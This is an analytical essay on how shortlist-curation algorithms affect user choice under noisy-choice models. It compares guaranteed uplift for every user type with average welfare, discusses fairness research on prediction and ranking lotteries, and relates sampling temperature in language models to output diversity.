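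In a second simulation, with Plackett-Luce errors, the rankings that put item 1 first also soon did better than the others as the values became more unequal. The differences among the rankings with item 1 first then faded, because in that model a wider gap in value makes mistakes rarer. The user eventually picks item 1 almost every time, whatever else is on the list.

When low-ranked items have some value, whether full agreement or partial disagreement helps the user more can depend on accuracy. In an example with ten items, Song and colleagues compare an algorithm that shares the user's ranking with one that agrees about her top five items and reverses the other five. For some combinations of accuracies, only the first algorithm beats the unaided user, and for others only the second does.

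Song and colleagues advise designers to focus on alignment where people know their own preferences well and less where they do not. These results complicate that advice, which suits people of middling accuracy best. A user who never errs gains nothing from disagreement, and a user who chooses almost at random gains very little. In the three-item example, replacing item 2 with item 3 on a list that contains her favourite raises her chance of picking the favourite by at most 11.6 points, at an accuracy of about 1.2. At an accuracy of 0.1, the gain is only 1.7 points, and the swap does harm if item 2 has any appreciable value.

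The model also counts only the value of the item the user picks. A film service that filled half its screen with films a viewer would never watch would score well in the top-item case, but real viewers might get irritated and leave.

### The agreement that guarantees uplift

Helpful disagreement requires the designer to know which items the user does not value. Song and colleagues also give a condition under which she is certain to gain. Suppose a user values only her top T items. She gets uplift if

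- the algorithm's true ranking has the same T items in its first T places, in the same order,
- the algorithm is exactly as accurate as she is, and
- the list is shorter than the full list but has more than one item (1 < k < m).

The algorithm may rank the worthless items in any order. The theorem of Donahue and colleagues about lists of two is a special case.

The proof works with cumulative probabilities. Let C_i be the probability that the user ends up with one of her i best items. Her expected utility is then

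(v_1 − v_2) × C_1 + (v_2 − v_3) × C_2 + … + v_m × C_m

Values never increase down her ranking, so none of the differences in brackets is negative. If the algorithm raises some of the C_i and lowers none, her expected utility cannot fall. This argument works for any set of values.

We can compare the C_i by treating an unaided choice as two stages. The user's noisy ranking first determines her top k items, and she then picks the one ranked first. An algorithm with her true ranking and her accuracy produces each possible set of k items with the same probability as her own ranking does. Choosing alone therefore differs from choosing with the system only in the second stage.

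In the second stage, the system gives her an advantage. If she chooses alone and items 1 and 3 come out on top, item 2 must be in last place. Item 1 is then ahead of item 3 with probability 0.731, the same as for two items that are neighbours in her true ranking. If the algorithm shows her items 1 and 3 instead, she ranks them afresh, and item 1 comes out ahead with probability 0.844. Song and colleagues prove that, in general, a fresh ranking of the shown items is at least as likely to put one of her better items first as her ranking alone is when those same items come out on top.

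In the three-item example, this advantage accounts for the whole 2.8-point rise in her chance of getting item 1. Her chance of getting one of her two best items rises by the same amount, from 91.0% to 93.8%. She therefore gains 2.8% of the difference in value between her best and worst items, whatever item 2 is worth.

One step of the published proof needs repair. It treats the first-stage probabilities for the algorithm and the user as equal whenever the two agree on the top T items. But the probability of a given set of items depends on where all of them stand in the true ranking, including the worthless ones. If a user with one favourite has the ranking 1, 2, 3 and the algorithm has 1, 3, 2, items 1 and 2 make up her top two 66.5% of the time but the algorithm's top two 24.5% of the time. The probabilities match only if the algorithm shares her entire ranking.

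The result about worthless items appears to close the gap. The proof works for an algorithm that shares her entire ranking. From there, we can reach the actual algorithm's ranking by repeatedly swapping pairs of worthless items that are still in her order. Each swap helps her, so she still gains at the end. The guarantee also needs an exception for the case where all m items are worth the same to her, because then it makes no difference which one she picks and no algorithm can help.

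Equal accuracy is sufficient for uplift but not necessary. She also gains from a noiseless algorithm that shares her ranking, because it always presents her true top k items, which raises every C_i except C_m and any others that were already certain. A much less accurate algorithm may not help, as in the five-item example.

### How much agreement a population would need

The guarantee applies to one type of user at a time. A single algorithm can satisfy it for every type only if all types value the same items in the same order, because the algorithm has only one true ranking and its top places must match all of theirs. The types may disagree only about items that none of them wants. All users must also be as accurate as the algorithm.

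Few populations are so uniform, and a small departure from the condition can make someone worse off. Suppose routes 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to Alice, and 0.5, 1 and 0 to Bob. The algorithm has Alice's ranking and shows two routes, and all three accuracies are 1. Alice's expected utility rises from 0.788 to 0.815, but Bob's falls from 0.788 to 0.741. He would gain only if his second choice were worth more than about 91% of his first.

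Bob and Alice agree here about which routes are worth taking, so Bob's loss is small compared with the 41 points he loses in the top-item case when the algorithm's ranking is 1, 3, 2. But uplift requires every user to do better with the system than alone, so the system still fails.

### Showing every item that someone values

In the top-item case, a different kind of agreement can guarantee uplift even for users who want entirely different things. Song and colleagues prove that if at least one item is no type's favourite, a noiseless algorithm achieves uplift by always showing exactly the set of items that are some type's favourite.

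The shortened list always includes each user's favourite, so removing other items can only prevent mistakes. Under the Mallows model, every mistake has some probability, so every type of user does strictly better. Users only need to agree that at least one item is nobody's favourite, and can otherwise differ in their rankings and accuracy.

With three routes, if Alice wants only route 1 and Bob only route 2, the algorithm should always show routes 1 and 2. If their true rankings are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, each then succeeds 73.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% alone. The algorithm with the ranking 1, 3, 2 would give Alice a slightly higher success rate, 74.0%, but it is the one that lowers Bob's success rate by 41 points.

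Users gain more from such a list if their tastes differ more. Suppose there are ten items, three of which are somebody's favourite, and everyone has an accuracy of 1. A user alone finds her favourite 63.2% of the time. If the other two favourites are her second and third choices, the list of three raises this to only 66.5%, because it still contains the items she is most likely to mistake for her favourite. If the other two are her least preferred items, she finds her favourite more than 99% of the time.

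Song and colleagues also prove that this list gives the highest average welfare of any noiseless algorithm that achieves uplift. A noiseless list that leaves out someone's favourite gives that type nothing, so it cannot achieve uplift, and adding an item that is nobody's favourite only adds another possible mistake. If the interface has a fixed number of places, more than there are favourites, the designer has to add some of these items. Everyone still gains as long as the list is shorter than the full one.

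The uplift part of the argument also works when each user values several items. If the algorithm removes only items that are worthless to everybody, each remaining item becomes more likely to be picked, so every type's expected utility rises. The resulting list may no longer be the best on average, since dropping an item that a few people value slightly might be better.

This approach requires much less of users than a shared ranking does, but the list must have room for every type's favourite, or for every valued item if users value several. Designers must also know what those items are. If they overlook a type, its favourite may be missing from the fixed list, and users of that type would then have no chance of finding it.

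## Why the best average can leave some users worse off

In the top-item case, a fixed list of everyone's favourites helps every type of user, and no other fixed list that helps every type has a higher average. Dropping the requirement that everyone gain may allow a list with a higher average, because a modest gain for a large group can outweigh a heavy loss for a small one when welfare is averaged.

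Take Alice and Bob again, with three routes, lists of two and accuracies of 1. Alice wants only route 1, Bob wants only route 2, and each ranks the other's favourite second. Suppose 90% of drivers are of Alice's type.

| Routes shown | Alice's success | Bob's success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three (alone) | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 84.4% | 0% | 76.0% |
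| 2 and 3 | 0% | 84.4% | 8.4% |

Showing routes 1 and 2 achieves uplift. Showing routes 1 and 3 gives a higher average whenever more than 86.6% of drivers are of Alice's type, because it replaces route 2, which Alice most often picks by mistake, with one she easily rejects. But this also removes the only route Bob wants.

### Why the best average needs no randomness

Each row of the table describes an algorithm that always shows the same set. An algorithm can also vary what it shows, but this never raises the highest average a designer can reach. Write U_i(S) for the expected utility of a type-i user who picks from the set S. The average welfare of always showing S is

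W(S) = p_1 × U_1(S) + p_2 × U_2(S) + … + p_n × U_n(S)

If the algorithm shows each set S with probability P(S), its average welfare is the sum of P(S) × W(S) over all the sets. This is a weighted average of the W(S), so it can't exceed the largest W(S). In the example, an algorithm that shows routes 1 and 2 half the time and routes 1 and 3 the other half averages 74.5%, midway between 73.1% for the first set and 76.0% for the second. It would do better to show routes 1 and 3 every time.

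Song and colleagues use this argument to prove that a noiseless algorithm maximises average welfare. The proof assumes only that a user's choice from a given set doesn't depend on how likely the algorithm was to show that set, so it holds without the Mallows formula. Under the Mallows model, an algorithm with finite accuracy shows every possible set some of the time, so its average falls below the maximum unless all the sets are equally good. The argument proves that a best set exists but doesn't identify it, and finding it can be computationally hard.

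The designer also has to be free to choose the ranking. If the ranking is fixed and bad, noise can raise the average. Song and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that ranks three items 1, 2, 3 and shows two of them, when only 1% of people value item 1 or item 2. Without noise, the other 99% never see anything they want. If those people all want only item 3, rank the items 3, 2, 1 and have an accuracy of 1, showing them a random pair would give them a 52.5% chance of success. Correcting the ranking so that the algorithm always shows items 1 and 3 would raise that chance to 84.4%.

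### Two groups with opposite tastes

Conflict between the two goals doesn't require one group's favourite to be the other group's likeliest mistake. Suppose there are four items, a, b, c and d. The majority has the ranking a, b, c, d, and the minority has the reverse, d, c, b, a. Each user's top two items are worth 1 to her and the other two are worth nothing. The algorithm shows two items, and everyone has an accuracy of 1. The Mallows formulas give these expected utilities:

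| Items shown | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| All four (alone) | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| a and b | 1 | 0 |
| a and d | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| a and c, or b and d | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| b and c | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| c and d | 0 | 1 |

Only the list of a and d achieves uplift. It contains each user's favourite item and her least preferred one, which she picks by mistake only 8.3% of the time. The list of a and b is perfect for the majority but useless to the minority.

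When the list changes from a and d to a and b, each majority user gains 0.083 and each minority user loses 0.917. The change raises the average if there are more than 11.1 majority users for every minority user, or a majority above 91.7%. At 95%, the list of a and b averages 0.95. The only list that achieves uplift still averages 0.917, so requiring uplift lowers the average by 0.033.

If the larger group makes up less than 91.7% of users, the list with the best average is also the one that achieves uplift. The designer has to choose between the two goals only when the larger group's share is at least that high.

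How large the majority has to be depends on how accurate the users are. At an accuracy of 0.5, a majority of 76.4% is enough to make a and b the best list on average. At an accuracy of 2, the majority has to exceed 99.4%, because accurate users hardly ever pick d when they want a, so replacing d with b helps them little. In this example, the minority is most at risk when the majority is error-prone, because error-prone users gain most from a list without tempting mistakes.

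### When 99 to 1 is not enough

Song and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two types of user who make up 99% and 1% of the population and have completely different preferences. They say that maximising average welfare would align the algorithm fully with the majority and hurt the minority. This is correct for the four-item example at an accuracy of 1, but whether it holds in other cases depends on how many items each user values and how many the algorithm shows.

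Suppose the two groups still have opposite rankings but each user values only her favourite. Alone, she finds it 64.4% of the time. The best item to show the majority alongside their favourite, a, is d, because they can reject it most easily. Item d is also the minority's favourite, so showing a and d gives both groups a success rate of 91.7%, while showing a and b would give the majority only 73.1%. The list with the best average would include the minority's favourite even if 99.9% of users belonged to the majority.

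The same holds for any longer catalogue and any list of at least two items. If a list includes a but not d, replacing one of its other items with d makes a easier to recognise and gives the minority a chance they didn't have. So with opposite rankings, the illustration works only if the list has room for just one item, or if users value several items, so that the majority would rather have another good item than one they can easily reject.

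Bob is worse off in the top-item case because his taste is close to Alice's. His favourite is her second choice, the item she most often confuses with her own favourite. When users are looking for one thing, the minority most at risk is one whose favourite is a close second for everybody else. A designer who checks only the groups whose tastes differ most from the majority's can easily overlook this minority.

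### What it costs to require uplift

In a simulation, Song and colleagues measured how much average welfare a designer gives up by insisting on uplift. Each user ranked six items, which were worth 1, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0 to her, from first to last. Users disagreed only about the order of the first three, so there were six types. The types' shares followed a Mallows distribution around one central ranking, and a parameter γ set how concentrated they were. At γ = 3, about 90.5% of users had the central ranking.

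The gap was largest in this concentrated population, when users had an accuracy of 1. The best average was 0.989 without the uplift requirement and 0.954 with it.

If the algorithm shows three items, the Mallows formulas reproduce both figures, apart from rounding. The higher figure matches a list of items 1, 2 and 6 (the two items most people want and one that nobody wants), and the lower figure matches a list of items 1, 2 and 3. The next table shows how each list affects each group.

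| Where users rank item 3 | Share of users | Alone | Items 1, 2, 6 | Items 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 95.0% | 0.916 | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| Second | 4.7% | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.955 |
| First | 0.2% | 0.916 | 0.851 | 0.955 |

The list with the better average fails to achieve uplift because 5% of users do worse with it than alone. Nearly all of them lose only 0.002, but ruling the list out would leave each of the other 95% worse off by 0.039. Requiring uplift seems to sacrifice quite a lot here, because a tiny loss rules out a list just as a serious one does. A designer willing to accept losses of up to 0.002 would still have to reject the list, but only because 0.2% of users lose 0.065.

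With a more evenly spread population, helping every user need not lower the average. At γ = 0.5 and the same accuracy, the list of items 1, 2 and 3, which helps everyone, averages 0.955, while the list of items 1, 2 and 6 averages only 0.943.

### Choosing a sushi menu for 5,000 people

Song and colleagues also compared the two goals using the real preferences of about 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. To keep the computation manageable, they used only each person's ranking of five of those kinds. The task was to choose a fixed menu of three from those five.

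Song and colleagues used real preferences but simulated the mistakes. The data don't separate a person's taste from her errors in reporting it, so they treated each reported ranking as the true one and then added random noise. The data also didn't include how much people liked each kind, so they used Borda scores, which give a person's favourite of the five 4 points, her second choice 3, and so on down to 0.

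The study compared three menus. One maximised average welfare, one followed the most common ranking, and one maximised the number of people who did better with the menu than alone. The study defines uplift as that number, which is a looser standard than requiring everyone to gain. No fixed menu of three could have met the stricter standard. All 120 possible rankings of the five kinds occur in the data, so each kind is somebody's favourite, and any menu of three leaves out two. With Mallows errors and Borda values, a person whose favourite is missing always does worse than she would alone.

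At most levels of accuracy, the menu with the best average benefited far fewer people than either of the others. The most common ranking did fairly well on both measures, which is a little surprising because only 126 people, or 2.5%, held that exact ranking. It may have worked because many others had similar tastes, which might not be true of other groups of diners.

The contrast arises partly because the average reflects how much each diner gains or loses, while the count of people who benefit reflects only whether she gains. Suppose an accurate diner gets her second choice because her favourite is not on the menu. She loses about a quarter of her possible utility, which has a limited effect on the average. But she is left out of the count, just like a diner whose two favourites are both missing. A menu of widely liked second choices could therefore have a good average while leaving many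 people slightly worse off than without it.

Song and colleagues also report that, once users pass a certain accuracy, all three menus benefit a smaller share of people. They conclude that a fixed algorithm helps more people when human judgement is noisier. A plausible reason is that more accurate people have fewer mistakes for a shorter menu to prevent, but still lose out if their favourite is missing.

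However, the Mallows formulas don't reproduce the reported fall in the share of people who benefit. For any fixed menu, once accuracy is above about 0.5, everyone whose favourite is on the menu gains and everyone else loses, so that share should stay the same as accuracy rises further. But the gains get smaller. At an accuracy of 5, a person choosing alone already averages 3.993 out of a possible 4, so no menu can add more than 0.007. A simulation that estimated utilities from random draws could easily miss gains this small, which might explain the reported fall. Either way, the share of people who benefit is a poor measure of how much a menu helps accurate users, because it includes people who gain almost nothing.

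### The case for each goal

Average welfare takes account of how much each person gains or loses, which uplift does not. Suppose someone had to choose a system before finding out which type of user she would be, and her chance of being each type equaled that type's share of users. If she cared only about her expected utility, she would choose the system with the best average. Uplift rules out any system that leaves even one type worse off than they would be alone, however few people belong to that type and however little they would lose.

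To calculate an average, though, the designer has to put everyone's utility on a common scale. Song and colleagues do this by assuming that all users are equally picky, so that a first choice is worth the same to everyone. Which list has the better average can depend heavily on that assumption. In the four-item example, suppose the items that minority users want are worth 12 to them rather than 1. The list of a and b now has the better average only if the majority exceeds 99.3% of users, compared with 91.7% before. This change doesn't affect uplift, which compares how each user does with the system only to how she does alone.

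A designer can't find the right scale by watching what people choose. Under the Mallows model, a user's choices depend only on her ranking and accuracy, so two users who match on both behave the same way even if one cares twelve times as much about the outcome. The designer would need other evidence, such as what people would pay or how badly a wrong choice would affect them.

Maximizing average welfare also requires good estimates of the population shares. Suppose a designer shows a and b because they believe the majority is 95% of users, but the true figure is 85%. The average is then 0.85, lower than the 0.881 people get without help. Showing a and d gives everyone 0.917 whatever the shares are.

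Maximising the average leaves minority users worse off in the model because they have to pick from the list. If they could ignore a list of a and b and choose from all four items, they would be back at 0.881. They would gain nothing from the system, but nobody would be worse off than without it. With a majority of 95%, the average would rise to 0.994, compared with 0.917 for the list that achieves uplift. Maximising the average seems fairly harmless for a film service that people can easily bypass, provided they notice when the list is wrong for them. The case for uplift is much stronger when people can't opt out or can't tell that the list is wrong for them, especially if the harm falls on a group that is already disadvantaged.

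Song and colleagues expect each goal to be right in some contexts and want designers to choose between them deliberately.

### Groups that lose from prediction systems

Research on prediction has also found that average performance can improve while particular groups do worse. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) modelled a person who makes a prediction with an algorithm's help. The model divides cases into regimes, such as different kinds of patient, and measures performance by loss, so lower numbers are better. A system has "fairness of benefit" if every regime has a lower loss with the algorithm than with the unaided human. This condition is the same as uplift, except that it applies to regimes instead of types of user.

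In one of their examples, the two regimes are equally common:

| | Unaided human | Algorithm alone | Human with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Regime 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The combined system achieves complementarity, since its average loss is lower than either the human's or the algorithm's. But the loss in regime 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. Losses also become almost equal across the two regimes, partly because regime 2 gets worse, so a designer who checked only for equal performance would approve of the system.

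Donahue and colleagues prove that fairness of benefit and complementarity are incompatible in their model. They assume that the combined loss in each regime lies between the human's loss and the algorithm's. If the combination beats the human in every regime, the algorithm must also beat the human in every regime. The combination then can't beat the algorithm in any regime, so its average loss can't be lower than the algorithm's.

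In the introduction to their paper, they claim that at least one group does worse whenever a system achieves complementarity, but they prove only that at least one group fails to gain. If the person in the example always relied on whichever source was better, the losses would be 0.20 and 0.35. The average would fall to 0.275, but the loss in regime 2 would be the same as without the algorithm.

The conflict also needn't arise in curation, where the assumption behind the proof can fail. When an algorithm shares a user's true ranking and is as accurate as she is, the two do better together than either does alone, rather than somewhere in between. A population of such users gets both uplift and complementarity. Uplift is at risk in curation because users want different things and the list has limited room.

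*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) examined medical models that use characteristics such as age and sex to make predictions about patients. Designers usually include these characteristics because they expect everyone to get more accurate predictions. In a model that screened 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex reduced the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These figures are for the training data, but similar effects appeared in the test data.

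This has happened in other cases too. Suriyakumar and colleagues set two conditions for personalised models. Every group should do at least as well with the personalised model as with a generic one, and no group should do better by claiming to be a different group. They tested a standard type of model on six clinical datasets, measuring performance by error rate. In four of the datasets, at least one group had a statistically significant violation of these conditions.

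These results use a generic model as the baseline, whereas uplift uses an unaided person. A patient could get worse predictions from the personalised model than from the generic one and still be better off than if her doctor had no model. The results are therefore not direct evidence that medical models fail to achieve uplift, but they do show that a designer who looks only at the overall error rate can easily miss a group's loss.

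One cause is that a simple model can't represent every group well. For instance, it may add a fixed amount of risk for being young and another for being female, and so overestimate the risk for young women if the two together raise risk by less than the sum. Another cause is a limit on how many inputs the model can use. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an example in which a model can use only one of two diagnostic measurements. The first reduces group B's errors from 20 to 5, and the second reduces group A's from 20 to 10. Each leaves the other group's errors at 20. A designer who minimises total errors picks the first measurement, so group A gets no benefit from personalisation.

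When a prediction model makes some groups worse off, those groups can be given predictions from a different model. Suriyakumar and colleagues studied a model that used sex and race to predict deaths among 2,066 critically ill patients with kidney injury. Compared with a generic model that didn't use these attributes, it reduced the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" racial category. Giving those two groups the generic model's predictions removed the harm without making predictions worse for other patients. The hospital can do this because it knows which group each patient belongs to. A curation algorithm that can't tell Alice from Bob doesn't have this option and has to find one rule that works for both.

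## What adding randomness does

A rule that has to serve both Alice and Bob can vary the list it shows from visit to visit. Varying the list never raises the best possible average, but it can achieve uplift when the list is too short to include everyone's favourite. Song and colleagues prove that in some settings an algorithm achieves uplift at a lower accuracy but fails to at a higher one.

### Three favourites and two places

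The proof uses three types of user, each of whom values only one item, different for each type. The algorithm shows two items, and the users' accuracy is so low that they choose almost at random. A noiseless algorithm always shows the same pair, so at least one type never sees its favourite. A noisy algorithm shows every item some of the time, so all three types have a chance of getting the item they want.

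Suppose there are ten items. A user who chooses at random finds her favourite 10% of the time alone, and 50% of the time from a pair that includes it. The algorithm has the true ranking 1, 2, 3, …, 10. The Mallows formulas give these success rates, with an average for the case in which the three types are equally common:

| Rule | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (alone) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
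| Noiseless | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Accuracy 2 | 49.1% | 43.3% | 6.5% | 33.0% |
| Accuracy 1 | 43.2% | 33.2% | 14.5% | 30.3% |
| Accuracy 0.69 | 37.5% | 28.2% | 16.4% | 27.4% |
| Accuracy 0.1 | 14.3% | 13.2% | 12.1% | 13.2% |
| Equal lottery over the three pairs of favourites | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

At an accuracy of 0.69, where exp(−φ) is 0.5, every type does better with the algorithm than alone. Type 3 gains only if item 3 is on more than 20% of lists, because she picks it from half of the lists that contain it. That requires an accuracy below about 1.52. Above this level, the algorithm favors items 1 and 2 too strongly for her to gain.

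Too much noise also eliminates the gain. As the accuracy approaches zero, the list becomes a random pair, and picking at random from it is the same as picking at random from all ten items.

The published proof uses the same noise level but a cruder bound. It gives type 3 a success rate of at least 1/16, which beats choosing at random only if there are more than 16 items. The bound counts only cases where item 3 comes first in the algorithm's noisy ranking, although item 3 also makes the list when it comes second. The exact formula shows that six items are enough.

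### Noise and designed lotteries

The last row of the table is a lottery over sets, a rule that picks which set to show at random, using probabilities the designer chose. This one shows items 1 and 2, items 1 and 3, or items 2 and 3, each a third of the time. Every type sees its favourite on two thirds of visits and picks it half the time when it appears, so every type succeeds on 33.3% of visits.

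If the types are equally common, the lottery spreads successes more evenly among them without changing the average success rate. Any pair of favourites gives two types a 50% chance of success and the third none, so the average is 33.3% whichever pair the algorithm shows.

Mallows noise lowers the average because it also puts unwanted items on the list. At an accuracy of 0.69, about 18% of the places go to the seven items that nobody values. The noise is also uneven, since item 3 always appears less often than items 1 and 2. No Mallows algorithm can give the worst-off type more than about 17%, half of what the lottery gives it.

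However, noise has one advantage over the lottery: it can help users the designer has overlooked. Suppose an overlooked fourth type wants item 4. The lottery never shows that item, so this type never succeeds. With the Mallows algorithm at an accuracy of 0.69, it succeeds 8.8% of the time, which is much better than under the lottery but slightly worse than choosing alone. If the overlooked type wants item 10, its success rate is only about 0.1%. Noise therefore protects overlooked users only if the algorithm ranks their favourite fairly high.

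A designer who can add a third place to the list doesn't need randomness, because a fixed list of everyone's favourites achieves uplift. It gives these near-random users a 33.3% chance of choosing their favourite, the same as the lottery. More accurate users can do much better with the fixed list, since the lottery leaves out each favourite a third of the time and can't give any type more than a 66.7% chance.

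### Whether a little noise is enough

Song and colleagues expect a little noise to bring large benefits with few downsides. If the algorithm occasionally includes a new item, users who want it will probably pick it, and the others will probably ignore it. They suggest that in a population split 99 to 1, a little randomness could make the minority much better off.

This is plausible as a claim about welfare, but uplift is a stricter condition. In the top-item case, each type's favourite must be on the list more often than that type finds it unaided. Users who are good at ignoring irrelevant items also tend to be good at finding their favourite, so listing it only occasionally isn't enough to give them uplift.

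The new item also takes another item's place. If nobody wanted the item it replaced, the designer could show the new one every time and wouldn't need randomness. In the example with three favourites and two places, each appearance of item 3 pushes out another type's favourite. Users of that type can ignore item 3, but they still lose their favourite.

The next table shows how much these effects matter. The algorithm starts by always showing items 1 and 2, then shows item 3 just often enough for type 3 to match its unaided baseline. It drops items 1 and 2 equally often to make room for item 3. Each type ranks the other two types' favourites last.

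| Users | Success alone | Chance of ignoring another type's favourite | How often item 3 must appear | Success of types 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost random, 10 items | 10% | 50% | 20% | Falls from 50% to 45% |
| Accuracy 1, 10 items | 63% | Over 99% | 63% | Falls from over 99% to 68% |
| Accuracy 0.05, 100 items | 5% | 97% | 5% | Falls from 97% to 95% |

Users with an accuracy of 1 almost never pick the wrong item from the list, yet types 1 and 2 each lose more than 30 percentage points. Type 3 does so well alone that the algorithm has to show item 3 on most lists.

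The claim holds in the last row. Users have little chance of finding their favourite among a hundred items, because many others are almost as appealing, but they can easily reject an item at the bottom of their ranking. The algorithm needs to show item 3 only about one time in twenty, and the other types lose two to three points. A large film catalogue may well fit this case. The claim is less convincing for short lists, or for users who are already good at finding what they want.

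Randomness adds little in the earlier example with four items and two groups with opposite tastes. Both groups get 0.881 alone and 0.917 from the list of a and d, while the majority's ideal list, a and b, gives the minority nothing. A designer who randomizes between these two lists can show the majority's list only about 4% of the time before the minority does worse than it would alone. If the majority makes up 95% of users, showing its list that often raises the average by only 0.001 compared with always showing a and d.

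Adding a little noise to the majority's list fails badly. If the algorithm shows a and d on 5% of visits and a and b on the rest, the minority's expected utility rises from zero to 0.046, far below 0.881.

More Mallows noise doesn't solve the problem either. An algorithm that ranks a and b first shows that pair at least as often as any of the other five possible pairs, so at least one time in six. The minority therefore gets at most 0.833 at any noise level. To achieve uplift, the designer has to change the ranking.

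### Lotteries in arguments about fairness

Song and colleagues connect their result to earlier work that uses randomness to make algorithms fairer. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018), for example, addresses fairness to the items in a ranking rather than to the people who use it. On a recruitment site, the items are job applicants, and those near the top get most of the attention.

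In one of Singh and Joachims's examples, six applicants are almost equally relevant to employers. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking them by relevance puts all the men first. If attention falls with position at the standard rate used in the paper, the women get about 45% less exposure than the men, even though their average relevance is only 0.03 lower. (The paper's figure is 30%, but its formula gives 45%.)

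The proposed solution is to choose the ranking by lottery. An optimisation program sets the probability of each applicant appearing in each position, maximising value to employers while giving the two groups equal average exposure. A second step converts those probabilities into a small number of complete rankings, each with its own chance of being drawn. In a version of the example with slightly different scores, two rankings are enough, and the usual measure of a ranking's value to employers falls by only 0.4%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031.

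Employers lose little because the applicants are so similar. Singh and Joachims point out that if the women's scores were close to zero, the same equal-exposure rule would produce the same lottery but a large loss for employers. A lottery over shortlists has a similar weakness, because users lose little if the lists are about equally good for them but a lot if one list is much better.

Singh and Joachims also recommend linking the random draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search gets the same ranking. This makes a site less confusing. But if the three-favourite lottery fixed each user's pair, a third of each type would never see their favourite, while the rest would succeed half the time. Each type would still average 33.3%, so the system would meet the definition of uplift, but a third of users would be permanently worse off than they were alone. A new draw on every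 visit would give each person their type's average over time.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) makes a moral case for lotteries based on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. For Broome, a person has a claim to something if fairness requires that she get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them outright overrides the other's claim. A lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome extends this to unequal claims, since it would be strange for a patient to lose all chance because her claim is very slightly weaker.

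Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions. People with stronger claims must have a better chance, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. Always choosing the strongest claimants violates the second condition. A lottery with equal chances violates the first when claims differ, so they propose a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims.

Satisfying these conditions doesn't guarantee uplift, or vice versa. Suppose the three types have claims of decreasing strength to see their favourite, and nobody has a claim to see the other seven items. A Mallows algorithm fills its list one item at a time and is more likely to pick items nearer the top of its ranking. At an accuracy of 2, it satisfies both conditions, but type 3 succeeds only 6.5% of the time, compared with 10% alone, so it doesn't achieve uplift. The equal lottery achieves uplift but violates the first condition,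 because the type with the strongest claim has no better chance than the others.

Uplift seems the better standard for something people can do without help, since a small chance of a good recommendation doesn't compensate them for losing the larger chance they had on their own. Broome's idea fits goods that people can't get for themselves, such as kidneys, where everyone's baseline is close to zero and any chance is an improvement.

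Jain and colleagues add that an algorithm's estimates of people's claims are uncertain, and that a fixed rule makes the same mistake about the same person every time. The problem is worse when many organisations rely on the same system. According to the paper, more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor for automated hiring tools, so an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software may also be rejected by the others.

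The same could happen with shortlists. If three services all show items 1 and 2, type 3 never finds item 3. But if each service runs the three-favourite lottery independently, the chance that all three leave out item 3 on a given day is 1 in 27, or 3.7%.

### What temperature does in a language model

Song and colleagues see their result as a reason for the non-zero temperature that many generative tools use by default. They also suggest that a tool could lower its temperature where people's opinions are more diverse. But noise helps in their proof because users want different things, so raising the temperature in those cases seems to fit their argument better.

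A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability P(x) to every possible next token x. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains, a temperature of t changes these probabilities to

P_t(x) = P(x)^(1/t) / Σ P(y)^(1/t)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens y. At t = 1, the probabilities stay the same. As t approaches zero, the model always chooses the likeliest token, and as t grows, the choice becomes more and more random. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 98.8% and 1.2%.

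This is the Plackett-Luce formula with log P(x) as the item's value and t as the noise parameter β. If every answer were a single token and the tool drew several different ones, raising the temperature would add much the same kind of noise as in the curation model.

Most answers are much longer, though, and temperature acts on each token separately. Two restaurant recommendations can differ in nearly every word and still name the same restaurant. Separate samples can also repeat each other, whereas a list in the curation model always has k different items. A higher temperature can therefore give different users their favourites only if it changes the content of the answers as well as the wording.

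Several recent studies suggest that adding randomness often changes the content of a model's answers very little. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), researchers asked language models for numerical ratings about emotional norms in Chile, Mexico and the United States, at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Higher temperatures mostly affected the format and length of the answers, while the ratings stayed largely the same. If users disagreed about the right rating, raising the temperature would do little for those the usual answer didn't suit.

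Stories show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that changing the temperature notably affected diversity in only one of the models tested, a supervised fine-tuned version of the open model OLMo. Changing top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens, had no discernible effect.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested models on 100 open-ended requests at a temperature of 2.0, with a filter that removed very unlikely tokens. A model's answers to the same request typically had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave very similar answers, sometimes sharing long passages, so switching to another chatbot may not help a user whose taste the first one misses.

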